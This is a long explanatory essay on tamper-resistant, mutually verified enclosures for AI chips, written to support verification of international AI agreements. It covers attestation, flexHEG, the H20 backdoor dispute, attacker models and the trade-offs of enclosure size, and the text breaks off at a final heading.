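# Secure and Mutually Verified Enclosures for AI Hardware

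## What an enclosure for AI hardware is and who must trust it

An enclosure for AI hardware is a physical and digital boundary around computing equipment, built so that one party can show another what the equipment is doing. It can surround a single chip, a rack or a whole data centre. Researchers in AI governance proposed such enclosures because states may one day want agreements about AI that none of them would sign on trust alone.

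Suppose a state keeps a rack of 72 AI chips, such as the one NVIDIA makes, on its own territory and has promised a rival not to train models above a certain size. The rival wants evidence that the rack runs only permitted work. The state is willing to provide it, but the models and data on the rack may be military or commercial secrets. Foreign inspectors with full access would see those secrets, but without inspectors the rival would have to rely on the state's promise. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and describes it as the central political difficulty for some AI agreements.

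The Prover is the state with the rack, and the Verifier is its rival. Under many agreements, each state would have both roles, since each would have its own racks to account for. The Prover houses the rack in its own building, so it has the best opportunity to cheat and also the most to lose if the monitoring equipment turns out to be a spying device.

### Roots of trust, attestation and confidential computing

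Remote attestation, which is already commercially available, solves part of the problem. It lets each party check for itself, without a common referee, what code a distant machine has loaded. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on audits in which neither side shows its data to the other, describes processors into which the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers during production. Such a secret is the device's root of trust, on which all later checks rest. As the machine starts, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, for each layer of firmware and software it loads. It then signs a report of these hashes with a key that traces back to the root of trust. A remote Verifier can check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the code both sides agreed on. The layers in the report make up the trusted computing base, and a flaw in any of them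 can invalidate the result.

Confidential computing builds on attestation and adds secrecy. The processor keeps code and data encrypted in memory, so an operator who pulls out the memory modules gets only ciphertext. In the case of the state with the rack, this would let Prover and Verifier both read a test's code, agree to it, and run it on a model that the Verifier never sees. Engineers call the protected area inside the processor an enclave. It is easy to confuse with an enclosure, which surrounds the processor and whatever is next to it.

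Enclaves are fast, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that users must trust the hardware vendor and the way it built the enclave. That is a lot to ask of a state whose rival is the vendor's home country. The scheme also fails if somebody extracts the secret from the chip, and Harack and colleagues point out that NVIDIA did not intend the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A Prover with a laboratory and a few months of undisturbed access to the chip could attempt such an attack.

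### Three kinds of protection against tampering

The hardware itself therefore needs protection. Tamper-resistant hardware takes more time, money or skill to modify. Tamper-evident hardware shows signs of interference that an inspection or a sensor will find. Tamper-responsive hardware reacts to interference, for example by erasing its keys or disabling the chip. The term "tamper-proof" is also common in this literature. Harack and colleagues reserve it for a theoretical device that nobody can modify without destroying it, but elsewhere it is best read as a goal.

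How much protection the rack needs depends on what the Prover has promised. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that tamper evidence is enough when the Verifier only wants to check claims about what the hardware has done. A Prover that opens many boxes to falsify the record will get caught, and presumably knows this. A promise about future use is harder to secure, because a government that has decided to leave the agreement no longer minds getting caught. It could cut open the boxes in plain view, remove the monitoring and keep using the chips. To prevent this, the box has to disable the chips before the attacker can bypass its checks.

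### What the boundary adds

An enclosure keeps tools away from a chip and also divides the hardware into units. The Prover can make a separate, checkable claim about each unit, such as "this rack exchanged only these data with the outside". The equipment that supports these claims can sit between the units, so nobody has to redesign the AI chips.

This matters because AI chips are almost impossible to inspect. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. No one can prove that two chips are identical either, so taking one apart reveals little for certain about another. The two sides could, however, directly inspect or jointly manufacture simpler components made with older processes. If all data entering or leaving the complex chips must pass through simple parts that both sides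 trust, they can rely on those parts to support the claim. This arrangement also works for older chips that lack confidential computing. One boundary can also sit inside another, with one around the rack and another around the building, so that a cheat has to defeat both and keep their records consistent.

Harack and colleagues sketch how this would work for a case like the rack. A gateway at its edge produces a cryptographic commitment for the data that cross the boundary, a short value that fixes the data without revealing them, and sends it to the Verifier. The Prover keeps the data and later sends them, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states built and guard together. Software there checks the data against the commitments to confirm that the Prover has not altered them, then runs the Verifier's tests. The Prover cannot see the test content in advance, because it could then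 prepare a model to pass. Only the results leave the building, and the centre deletes the rest. The Verifier learns whether the rack was used within the rules and, if everything works, nothing else about the model.

Harack and colleagues call this ideal verifiable confidential computing. They knew of no existing system that reached it, though they thought existing hardware could approximate it.

### From flexHEG to "secure and mutually verified"

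The idea of a monitored enclosure around AI chips took its present form in August 2024, under the name flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. The *Memo* (2024) that introduced it set two requirements. Any technically viable way to bypass the check, including sophisticated physical tampering, must leave the device permanently useless. Decision-makers must also be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

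The design had four layers:

- a secure processor that decides whether a computation complies with the rules;
- the inputs it needs for that decision, such as a trustworthy clock and a view of the instructions going to the AI chip;
- sensors that detect intrusion, tied to a mechanism that destroys the chip (the memo suggests nanothermite, a material that burns extremely hot);
- a power source that works when the box is unplugged.

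The memo rated the components between 2 and 6 on the usual technology readiness scale, which runs to 9, and set a goal of 7 or above for all of them. According to the memo, a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes by the end of 2025.

Later that month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) described the architecture in more detail in *Interim Report*. Each AI chip sits in an enclosure with its memory and a secure processor. All data passing between the chip and the outside world goes through the processor, which can read, block, encrypt and sign it. New rules arrive as firmware, which the processor accepts only if a set number of authorised parties (any *k* out of *n*) have signed it, so no single government can change the rules alone. If someone attacks the enclosure, it wipes the secrets on the AI chip and the secure processor, and blows many microscopic fuses on the AI chip.

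By April 2025 the secure processor had been renamed the "guarantee processor". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) allows several chips to share one enclosure and makes automatic enforcement optional. In the original vision, which the paper credits to David Dalrymple, the device would enforce agreed rules entirely by itself, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The memo had promised to do away with chip registries and human inspections. Eight months later, the paper judged much of this infeasible, at least for early versions. A processor cannot measure malicious intent, and a device that nobody ever visits has to be close to flawless, which no new technology can be trusted to be. The paper concluded that occasional physical inspections were probably a practical necessity, and inspectors need a list of where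 the devices are.

This seems to me the most important turn in the short history of the idea, because it

 moved part of the burden from the box to the people who check it. Once inspection is part of the design, both sides need to be able to do it.

The owner of the hardware and the authority governing it need different assurances. In *flexHEG*, a recorded talk, Davidad (the name Dalrymple goes by) describes them using the standard vocabulary of information security. The owner must be able to trust that the device will never help anyone read the owner's data covertly or tamper with them, whatever firmware updates come later. The governing authority must be able to trust that the device will refuse forbidden computations, even if the owner has a foreign government's help in attacking it. The owner must also be able to trust that the authority has no hidden way to switch the hardware off outside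 the published rules. The same device has to satisfy both parties on all these points, and neither will accept the other's word as proof.

Harack and colleagues took the enclosure out of this particular design. In section 2.5 of their report the boundary may run around any unit of hardware, whether or not the chips inside have governance features of their own, and flexHEG becomes one example among several. Their condition is that enclosures "need to be secure and mutually verified". They discuss both terms at length without reducing either to a formula, so working definitions are useful:

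- An enclosure is **secure** if an attacker, including the party that hosts it, cannot steal its secrets or get round its checks without wrecking the hardware or leaving a trace that the other party will find in time.
- An enclosure is **mutually verified** if Prover and Verifier can each check for themselves that the hardware and code do what the two agreed and nothing else.

### What exists in late 2026

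Intel and AMD offer confidential computing on server processors, and NVIDIA offers it on its Hopper and Blackwell chips. Supermicro's vendor page, *Secure AI*, advertises it for a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips much like the one in the example. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports a demonstration of the technology in something like the intended role by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The parties inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks the approach is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers never meant it to withstand a determined attack by a great power.

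Physical enclosures for AI chips are at an earlier stage. In 2024 the flexHEG group was building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts, at under $5,000 a unit, and said it would not meet the full security requirements. In a hiring notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h says TamperSec develops secure enclosures for AI hardware and describes a product that stops even nanometre-scale modifications of the chip. This is the company's own claim, made while recruiting engineers to work on the design, and a buyer should want independent testers to attack the product before believing it.

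The complete system, with an auditable guarantee processor inside an enclosure that can resist a state, exists only as a design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility survey of such mechanisms, rates flexHEG-based claims as "requires R&D". Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, ask for a publicly backed research programme to do that work. The neutral data center in Harack and colleagues' scheme is also a proposal.

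Time is a problem even if the engineering goes well. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centre projects of this decade. But they estimated that building it into new chips would take 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier AI development, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in all. If a manufacturer started in late 2026, the transition would finish between mid-2030 and 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that older chips would meanwhile keep running with few or no guarantees. This has led to interest in enclosures and network equipment that engineers can add to existing machines. Harack and colleagues thought that such off-chip equipment might take as little as several months of focused work, though they said that the difficulty and cost of deploying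 their network scheme at scale were open questions.

The proposals treat enclosures as something a future treaty could require. In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about data centre computations, but that about five years of serious effort could change this. In April 2026, Harack still discussed an oversight treaty between the United States and China as a hypothetical.

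## Why security and mutual verification need each other

An enclosure can meet one of the two requirements and fail the other. Suppose the box around the 72-chip rack is impossible to open without leaving a trace, but the Prover designed and built it alone. The Verifier receives reports that the rack followed the rules, but has only the Prover's word that they are accurate. The Prover could have rigged the box to issue the same reports whatever the rack did, and the Verifier couldn't tell from outside. If the Verifier had built the box instead, the Prover would have to worry about a hidden transmitter or off switch. Either way, one side has to trust the builder, which the enclosure was meant to make unnecessary.

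Suppose the two sides build the enclosure together and check every part, but it is easy to open. Both know what is inside on the day of the inspection, but the Prover can later replace the monitoring processor with a doctored copy and put the original back before the inspectors return. Harack and colleagues warn that unrestricted physical access by a competent state undermines every form of hardware governance. Miniaturisation adds to the difficulty, since a tiny transmitter is easy to bring into a building and hard to find. Easy access is also a problem for an honest Prover, which cannot show that it left the enclosure alone.

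Some invented numbers make the dependence clearer. Say the Verifier starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the Prover is cheating. An honest rack always produces a clean report, and a cheating rack produces one with probability *m*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the Prover is cheating despite a clean report is

0.2*m* / (0.2*m* + 0.8)

If *m* is 5%, a clean report lowers the Verifier's suspicion from 20% to about 1%. If the box is rigged, *m* is 100% and the suspicion stays at 20%. If the Verifier considers these cases equally likely, a clean report lowers its suspicion only to about 12%, which is probably too high for an agreement about military technology. Security keeps *m* low, including between inspections, and mutual verification gives the Verifier a reason to believe that it is low.

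Each requirement also makes the other easier to meet. If breaking into the enclosure takes ten weeks of undisturbed work, inspectors who come every eight weeks can catch an attempt in progress, whereas if it takes an afternoon, they would have to be on site constantly. Fewer visits also give inspectors fewer chances to see something secret. In turn, a design that engineers from both sides have tried to break is likely to have fewer flaws than one that only its builder has examined.

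### The four cases

| Enclosure | What the Prover can rationally believe | What the Verifier can rationally believe |
|---|---|---|
| Secure and mutually verified | Only the agreed data leave the rack, and nobody can switch it off outside the agreed rules. | The reports are good evidence of what this rack did. They are no evidence about racks that the Prover never declared. |
| Secure, not mutually verified | If the Prover built the box, its secrets are safe. If the Verifier built it, the box may be a spying device. | If the Verifier built the box, the reports are sound. If the Prover built it, they are worth as much as the Prover's promise. |
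| Mutually verified, not secure | The box contained nothing hostile on inspection day. Somebody may have added something since, and the Prover cannot prove its own innocence. | The box was in order on inspection day. Later reports may come from altered hardware. |
| Neither | The box may leak secrets, and clean reports will not clear the Prover of suspicion. | The reports add nothing to the Prover's promise. |

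The parties will not always know whether an enclosure is secure. If the Prover built it, the Verifier cannot tell, so even an excellent enclosure does little to reassure the Verifier. Mutual verification can also fail if both sides examine the design and miss the same flaw. They will then believe the enclosure is secure until one of them finds the flaw, and that side may choose not to tell the other.

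### The H20 dispute

Often the builder is a company from one of the two countries. Chinese regulators faced this problem in 2025 with the H20, an AI chip that NVIDIA sold in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA on 31 July over concerns that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator told the company to explain the risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and to submit supporting materials. Such a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. The state news agency Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips.

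NVIDIA told a Chinese newspaper the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. The company's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes the denial at greater length and recommends internal testing, independent validation and compliance with security standards. However, it names no validator and gives buyers no way to check an H20 for themselves.

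On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) cited unnamed people who said that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices over the previous few weeks discouraging use of the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work.

NVIDIA's denial may well be true, but a company whose chips had a backdoor would issue the same one, so a suspicious buyer learns little from it. Design files would help only somewhat, since nobody can check that a finished chip this complex matches them. Beijing may have issued the notices partly to help Chinese chipmakers, so they are an imperfect measure of distrust. But if China were the Prover under some future agreement, part of its hardware could come from the Verifier's country, and the question of backdoors would arise for every component of the enclosure.

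The blog post also argues against built-in controls in general, citing the Clipper chip. The US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced this encryption chip in 1993 with a backdoor for the government, and researchers found fundamental flaws in it. NVIDIA concludes that such controls create single points of failure and undermine users' confidence. This argument is strong against a secret control that one government imposes, but weaker against an enclosure whose rules both sides have read and can only change together. An attacker who obtained the keys to such an enclosure could still do a lot of damage.

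### Where the requirements conflict

Work on security can undermine mutual verification, and vice versa. According to Harack and colleagues, the severity of this transparency-security tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant information a check reveals, and how much the Verifier's own intelligence services already know. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because inspectors would have had to gather information on civilian biotechnology, possibly including trade secrets. An enclosure cannot make a military model less sensitive, but it can narrow what the Verifier needs to check, ideally to whether the use of a particular rack complied with the rules.

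Answering even a narrow question requires sending information out of the enclosure. Harack and colleagues think that evidence must flow out more or less continuously to be credible, and that each flow gives attackers another route. For example, if a power meter samples a chip's power draw 1,000 times a second, an attacker can under some conditions use the readings to extract data, even when the chip uses confidential computing.

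Harack and colleagues reply that any channel an attacker could use can also carry evidence. The same meter could report only averages, which reveal far less but still help to confirm that the rack did roughly the amount of work the Prover declared. Where even averages are sensitive, only jointly approved checking software would read them. If each sensor has its own root of trust, a cheat has to fool all of them at once. In their example, a cheat with a 20% chance of getting past one check and a 5% chance of getting past another has a 1% chance of getting past both, provided the checks fail independently. Two sensors with the same faulty component would not meet that condition.

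More channels can reassure the Verifier, who worries about cheating, but they also increase the Prover's risk of a leak. If each of five channels has a 5% chance of leaking something important, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 23%.

The reply works better for channels that already exist than for new ones. The rack will draw power and give off heat and noise whether or not anyone monitors it. Watching those signals adds little risk if the readings stay protected, and it may even expose a bug planted by someone else. A new data link built for verification does add risk, and the reply only shifts the problem to the equipment that filters and encrypts the link's traffic. Harack and colleagues do not claim to have a complete answer, and they say that each channel needs extensive practical work. They also suggest that verification would bring money and attention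 to security, and might leave the hardware safer than it would otherwise be. This is plausible, but security would have to improve a great deal. In 2025 they wrote that nobody believed any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities.

A more drastic solution is to let no data out. Davidad wants every core function of a flexHEG device to work behind a data diode, a connection that physically allows data to flow in only one direction. For example, a device could check its location using signed satellite broadcasts, without transmitting anything. A diode suits a device that refuses forbidden work by itself, but it also stops the device from sending out evidence. A Verifier who wants to know what the rack has done would have to wait for the next inspection, and rely on the security of the box in the meantime.

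### What inspectors see

Harack and colleagues say that an inspector who walks through an AI data centre learns few secrets from it. They advise states not to put AI hardware next to advanced weapons or the factories that make them, because an inspector may learn more from those. Keeping them apart is cheap if planners do it early, and it should solve much of the problem at ordinary sites, but it does not help when the location of the hardware is itself a military secret.

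Chip factories are a harder case. Finished advanced chips are too complex to check, so both sides would have to watch the chips being designed and made. Companies such as NVIDIA and the manufacturer TSMC owe part of their lead to trade secrets that observers might learn. Harack and colleagues expect intense opposition from the companies and their governments.

Surrounding an unverified AI chip with simpler parts that can be checked protects the secrets. This replaces a political problem with an engineering one, which is probably an improvement, but engineers then have to find a way to monitor very fast hardware with these slower parts.

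### Open and confidential designs

Mutual verification requires both sides to see the design of the enclosure. The attacker best placed to open the enclosure is the Prover, who keeps it in its own building and needs to know the design before accepting it. The designers therefore have to assume from the start that their strongest opponent has the plans. Publishing the design would help only outside attackers, such as a third state that wants to steal the model. Confidentiality has some value against them, especially for physical defences, because knowing where the sensors are helps an attacker.

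Harack and colleagues propose developing the sensitive parts of the verification system either jointly, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, or in the open, with bounties for anyone who finds an important flaw. They argue that open development could bring more adversarial testing than even the great powers could easily do themselves.

Bounties work best when the person who finds a flaw wants the money. A state that discovers a way to cheat undetected has good reason to keep it secret, and a prize is unlikely to change that. A public bounty programme can still help, because somebody else may find and report the same flaw.

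Commercial designs are a poor starting point. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, observe that manufacturers rush new chips to market and usually design them with less determined attackers in mind. Customers are also poorly equipped to judge how secure the chips are. Aarne and Petrie see more promise in open-source projects such as OpenTitan, a design for a security chip, and seL4, the core of an operating system, though they note that these are usually poorly funded.

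Publishing a design does not remove all suspicion. Some people suspect that the NSA planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, although anyone could read both. Aarne and Petrie think such weaknesses would be much harder to hide if the designers had to justify each choice to partners who did not trust them. They add that a suspicious state might still insist on a new joint design, and that the physical enclosure is the part with the strongest case for one. Reviewers can often check code and circuit logic with formal methods, but tamper protection is a less established science.

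One objection is that none of this requires open source. A law could oblige chip vendors to let outside experts audit their designs under a non-disclosure agreement, which would protect the vendors' trade secrets. Closed systems can be very secure, and a simple design that an auditor can fully understand may be safer than a published one too complicated to check.

Confidential audits are a good solution when a government wants to check a company in its own jurisdiction. Between rival states, they mostly shift the problem from trusting the builder to trusting the auditors. If the auditors come from the vendor's country, the other state has to take their word. If they come from the other state, the vendor's government has to expect them to report home, even if they signed confidentiality agreements. Confidential audits could still work for parts that the two governments are willing to show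 each other but not the public. Each would send its own experts, so the audit would in effect be a joint review.

States that cannot agree on any design for a guarantee processor could each make their own. In a scheme that Aarne and Petrie describe, two blocs each make a processor to the same specification. All data pass through both processors, and the device locks down if their outputs differ, so each bloc only has to trust its own processor. The duplication would add overhead, but Aarne and Petrie say that a rise from, for example, 5% to 10% would not be fatal to the proposal.

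The mechanism that compares the outputs still needs protection, so trusting it depends on trusting the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. This protects better against a weak enclosure than against one used for spying. If the rival's layer contains a transmitter, the Prover needs its own layer outside it to block the signal.

### Secret tests in an open system

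The Verifier's tests have to stay hidden from the Prover, so Harack and colleagues would keep at least some of the test content secret and make the infrastructure open. This resolves the conflict for the infrastructure, because reviewers anywhere can study the hardware and software without learning what the tests contain.

The Prover then has to let a rival run secret tests on its models. Harack and colleagues point out that the Verifier could use such a test to find out whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so learn about a weakness in the Prover's forces. Limiting the output is not enough to prevent this. A hundred yes-or-no results can reveal at most 100 bits about a model, a tiny fraction of its size, but one bit is enough to answer the camouflage question.

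The Prover could insist on screening the tests with its own software, but the Verifier would then want someone to check what that software does with them. Harack and colleagues suggest that neutral states might examine the private material, or that everyone could use public screening tools, which a sophisticated Verifier could get around with some effort. The Prover could also refuse a test, at the risk of looking guilty. These measures would make spying through tests harder, but the Prover would still have to trust the neutral state or the screening tool.

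## Setting the requirement: attackers, guarantees and size

Before anyone designs an enclosure, the two sides have to agree on who might attack it, what it has to guarantee and how much hardware it will hold. These choices affect each other. A box that only has to show signs of tampering is much easier to build than one that has to disable its contents in time, and a box around one chip faces different attacks from a fence around a building.

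### Who might attack

The Prover is the hardest attacker to stop, because the rack stands in its building. It can bring in any tool and work undisturbed between inspections. Petrie and Aarne list several possible attacks. The Prover could exploit a bug in the firmware, disguise a forbidden workload so that the checking rules misclassify it, or open the box and reset the counter that records how much computing the chips have done. It could also leave the box alone and secretly connect two clusters that are supposed to be separate, or steal the keys that authorise the devices.

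The Verifier may want to read the Prover's models and data, or to plant something that would let it sabotage the rack later. Petrie and Aarne mention a shutdown triggered by a signal or a timer, and small, unpredictable errors, like those caused by the Stuxnet malware, that slow down the Prover's research. The Verifier rarely gets near the rack, so its best opportunities come when its engineers help design the enclosure. The Prover's engineers also help design it, so either state could push for a wall that a particular laser attack can get through, or for a component whose wiring leaks signals under conditions that only its own experts know how to create. Petrie and Aarne think such flaws may be very hard to rule out.

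Manufacturers can compromise the most chips at once, because a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or production affects the whole production run. A state laboratory can edit the circuits of a single chip with a focused ion beam, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes doing this to thousands of chips as economically implausible. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give each a reason to make enclosures that the other cannot bypass. The builder would have no access to the finished units, which should make any backdoor hard to exploit. They advise against this arrangement for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw there could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

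Third parties mostly want to steal a model. The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) sorts such attackers into five classes: amateurs; professional opportunists; criminal syndicates and insiders; leading cyber-capable institutions running standard operations; and the most capable institutions running top-priority operations. The rack needs protection against the highest class, since a third state may want a military model as badly as the Verifier does. The RAND scale measures only skill and resources, so to use it for an enclosure, the two sides also have to consider how much physical access an attacker has and whether it minds getting caught.

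### Covert and overt attackers

A covert attacker fails if anyone discovers the attack, while an overt attacker doesn't need secrecy. Petrie and Aarne treat a company under domestic regulation as covert, and expect it to involve only a few trusted employees for fear of whistleblowers. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests involved dozens of people. A state that secretly breaks a treaty might use hundreds of specialists. A state that breaks it openly could assign thousands of experts to look for flaws, then exploit whatever they find across its whole stock of chips.

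The same state can be covert for years and become overt the day it leaves the agreement. Its engineers can also practise in secret on spare hardware long before the government decides whether to use the results.

The number of units an attacker has to open matters as much as its skill. According to Aarne and Petrie, stealing a powerful model may take only one compromised device, and breaking rules about fine-tuning or deployment may take a few, but breaking rules about developing new models takes many. As examples of large training runs, Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's largest Llama 3 model, trained on 16,000 chips, which would fill 223 racks of 72, and the V3 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained on 2,048 chips, which would fill 29. Newer chips are faster, so the same runs would need fewer racks today.

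Suppose each break-in has only a 2% chance of being noticed, independently of the others. Someone who needs one rack will almost certainly succeed. Someone who needs 29 has a 44% chance of being caught at least once, and someone who needs 223 has a 99% chance. The same enclosure could be good enough to support a limit on large training runs but nearly useless for protecting a secret model.

### What AI changes about digital interfaces

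This arithmetic only works for attacks that someone has to repeat by hand. An attacker who finds a firmware flaw can use it on every rack with that firmware, at little extra cost or risk.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne measured an attacker's resources largely in people. By 2026, AI systems that search for software vulnerabilities had made this a poor guide to digital attacks. Much of the search can now run on chips, and a Prover with AI hardware worth monitoring has many of them. A smaller human team also means fewer potential whistleblowers, which weakens one of the main checks on covert attackers. Automated searches were already useful without modern AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites work in which automated tools rediscovered interface flaws that analysts had found by hand in the secure enclaves of small microcontrollers.

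It is therefore safer to assume that a capable attacker knows at least one unpublished flaw in every complex digital interface on the boundary. The enclosure should have as few of these interfaces as possible, and the code behind each should be short enough for both sides to examine completely. No single flaw should let an attacker both run forbidden work and hide it, which is another reason to give each sensor its own root of trust.

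Defenders can run the same searches before they accept a design. This helps more with small, open components than with a chip vendor's proprietary firmware, which the two states may be unable to read and only the vendor can fix. Physical attacks have changed less, because somebody still has to cut, drill or probe the hardware.

### How secure is secure enough

Petrie and Aarne want circumvention to be not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances, once inspections, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers are taken into account. This standard is sensible and doesn't require perfect security, but their historical example is a bad one. They credit the Biological Weapons Convention with making secret violations less worthwhile through impromptu inspections, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

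Harack and colleagues point out that a Verifier needs more than certainty about the monitored hardware. If a flawless system covers 80% of the Prover's chips, the Verifier still has to decide how much to worry about the other 20%. Spending heavily to improve the enclosure makes little sense if the Prover could do the forbidden work elsewhere.

### Matching the protection to the guarantee

Petrie and Aarne's rule is that tamper evidence is enough for claims about past use but not for promises about the future. Even an enclosure that only has to support claims about the past should also erase the secret key that signs its reports when somebody opens it. Otherwise, the Prover could open the enclosure, copy the key and keep signing false reports that look genuine until the next inspection. If the key is erased, the reports stop, and the Verifier knows that something has happened.

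Petrie and Aarne describe one way to do this with a physical unclonable function, a structure whose random manufacturing variation acts as a fingerprint. The device derives its key from measurements of the enclosure wall, so damage to the wall destroys the key.

| Guarantee | Attacker it has to stop | Minimum protection |
|---|---|---|
| The rack kept to the rules since the last inspection | Covert Prover | Tamper evidence, and loss of the signing key when someone opens the box |
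| Nobody has read the Prover's models or data | Verifier or a third party | Erasure of keys and data before the attacker reaches them, and an alarm so that the owner stops using the unit |
| The rack will keep to the rules even if the Prover leaves the agreement | Overt Prover | Permanent disabling of the chips before the attacker can bypass the checks |

An enclosure can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, a seal that inspectors check every two months is useful against a covert Prover, but it doesn't help the owner of a stolen model, who learns of the theft too late.

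### Is tamper evidence enough for a treaty?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* divides attackers into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors and nation-states. It argues that for the first two, cheating only has to be more expensive than complying. No practical barrier will keep out a nation-state with a semiconductor laboratory, so the standard should be that its attacks leave traces that others can find by inspecting the hardware, cutting open sample chips or comparing records. The paper's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies what states do with nuclear material but relies on their consent and cannot remotely disable their nuclear facilities.

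The paper also makes the political argument that remote off-switches would concentrate control over essential infrastructure in the few states that produce advanced chips, above all the United States, and that importing states would resist. This objection is weaker if both parties control the switch jointly, but the paper notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

Tamper-evident enclosures also have practical advantages over ones that disable the chips. Petrie and Aarne expect them to be simpler and faster to build, because they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. A false alarm leads to an extra inspection instead of the loss of 72 expensive chips. Disablement may not work against state attackers, who Petrie and Aarne think can probably defeat the best enclosures available today.

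The best argument on the other side is that a state could finish training a model before anyone stops it. A state caught diverting nuclear material may still have a lot of work to do before it has a weapon, whereas AI chips are ready to use as soon as someone removes the checks. Meta's Llama 3 run took 54 days and DeepSeek's V3 run took 56. If inspectors come every eight weeks, a state that opens its racks the day after a visit could complete a run of about that length before they return. Loss of the signing key would alert the Verifier much sooner, but an alert doesn't stop the run. The state can copy and hide the finished model's files, so it may be impossible to confiscate them all.

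The Verifier would have to rely on retaliation. Aarne and Petrie assume that the threat of retaliation can deter any attack that others can detect. This seems reasonable for violations with modest benefits, but much less so if a government believes that one more model will give it a decisive military advantage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* itself rates hardware off-switches as a strong fit for a multilateral treaty and includes them in the core of its proposed architecture. This is hard to reconcile with tamper evidence as the general standard, because an off-switch is little use after a withdrawal if the owner can take its time removing it, even if doing so leaves traces.

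On balance, tamper evidence with loss of the signing key is the better standard for a first agreement because engineers could deliver it sooner and states are more likely to accept it. It is unsuitable for any agreement that would fail if one party had two months of unrestricted use of the hardware. Negotiators should work out whether this applies to their agreement before they choose the hardware, and they should not describe an enclosure that only records violations as one that prevents them.

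### How much hardware to enclose

The boundary can surround one chip, a server, a pod, a shipping container or a data centre. A boundary on the chip itself forces an attacker to use advanced tools. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy, because they do not have to fit tightly around a particular chip. However, a larger enclosure has more surface where flaws can occur, and a break-in exposes more hardware.

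Size also determines what the enclosure can be used to prove. Large models run on many chips at once, and each chip may appear only to multiply matrices, so a Verifier with chip-sized enclosures has to combine records from all of them to find out what the whole job was. A pod contains the chips that work together on a task, so Harack and colleagues consider it well suited to verifying claims about training steps or exchanges with users. With a boundary around a whole data centre, the Verifier can see what entered and left the site but learns much less about what happened inside.

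Another reason to enclose a whole pod is that less data crosses the boundary. According to Petrie and Aarne, an NVIDIA H100 chip can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips in its group, compared with 128 gigabytes a second with the wider network. They estimate very roughly that encrypting the traffic between chips would take about 3% of a chip's computing power, compared with 0.5% for the traffic to the wider network. A boundary around each chip would have to protect the larger flow, which a boundary around the pod keeps inside.

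The main disadvantage of large enclosures is that they have to be opened more often for repairs. Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware issues. If all 466 had been unexpected, there would have been about 363 hardware faults, or one per chip every six and a half years. The table below applies this rate to 16,000 chips, assuming four chips per server and four racks per container. The figures are upper estimates of how often someone might need to open a unit, since technicians can fix many faults without touching the hardware. They are also rough, since newer chips may fail at a different rate.

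| Enclosure | What it can prove | Units for 16,000 chips | Hardware faults per unit | Ease of inspection | Exposure of location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | What entered and left this chip | 16,000 | One in 6.5 years | Many small seals to check; the chip itself is too complex to verify | Low if the Prover can bring units to the inspectors |
| Server | What a four-chip job took in and produced | 4,000 | One in 20 months | Inspectors can open it on a bench | Low if the Prover can bring units to the inspectors |
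| Pod (72-chip rack) | What a training or user-facing job took in and produced | 223 | One in 33 days | Inspectors can walk round it and open it on site | Inspectors know the site |
| Shipping container | The same for each rack inside, and that nobody has altered the contents since the joint check | 56 | One in 8 days | Full checks only at a joint facility | Hidden, unless the monitoring data give it away |
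| Data centre | What crossed the site boundary and which equipment is on the site | 1 | Six or seven a day | Long first inspection, then constant monitoring of entrances and staff | Fully known |

### What the owner will pay

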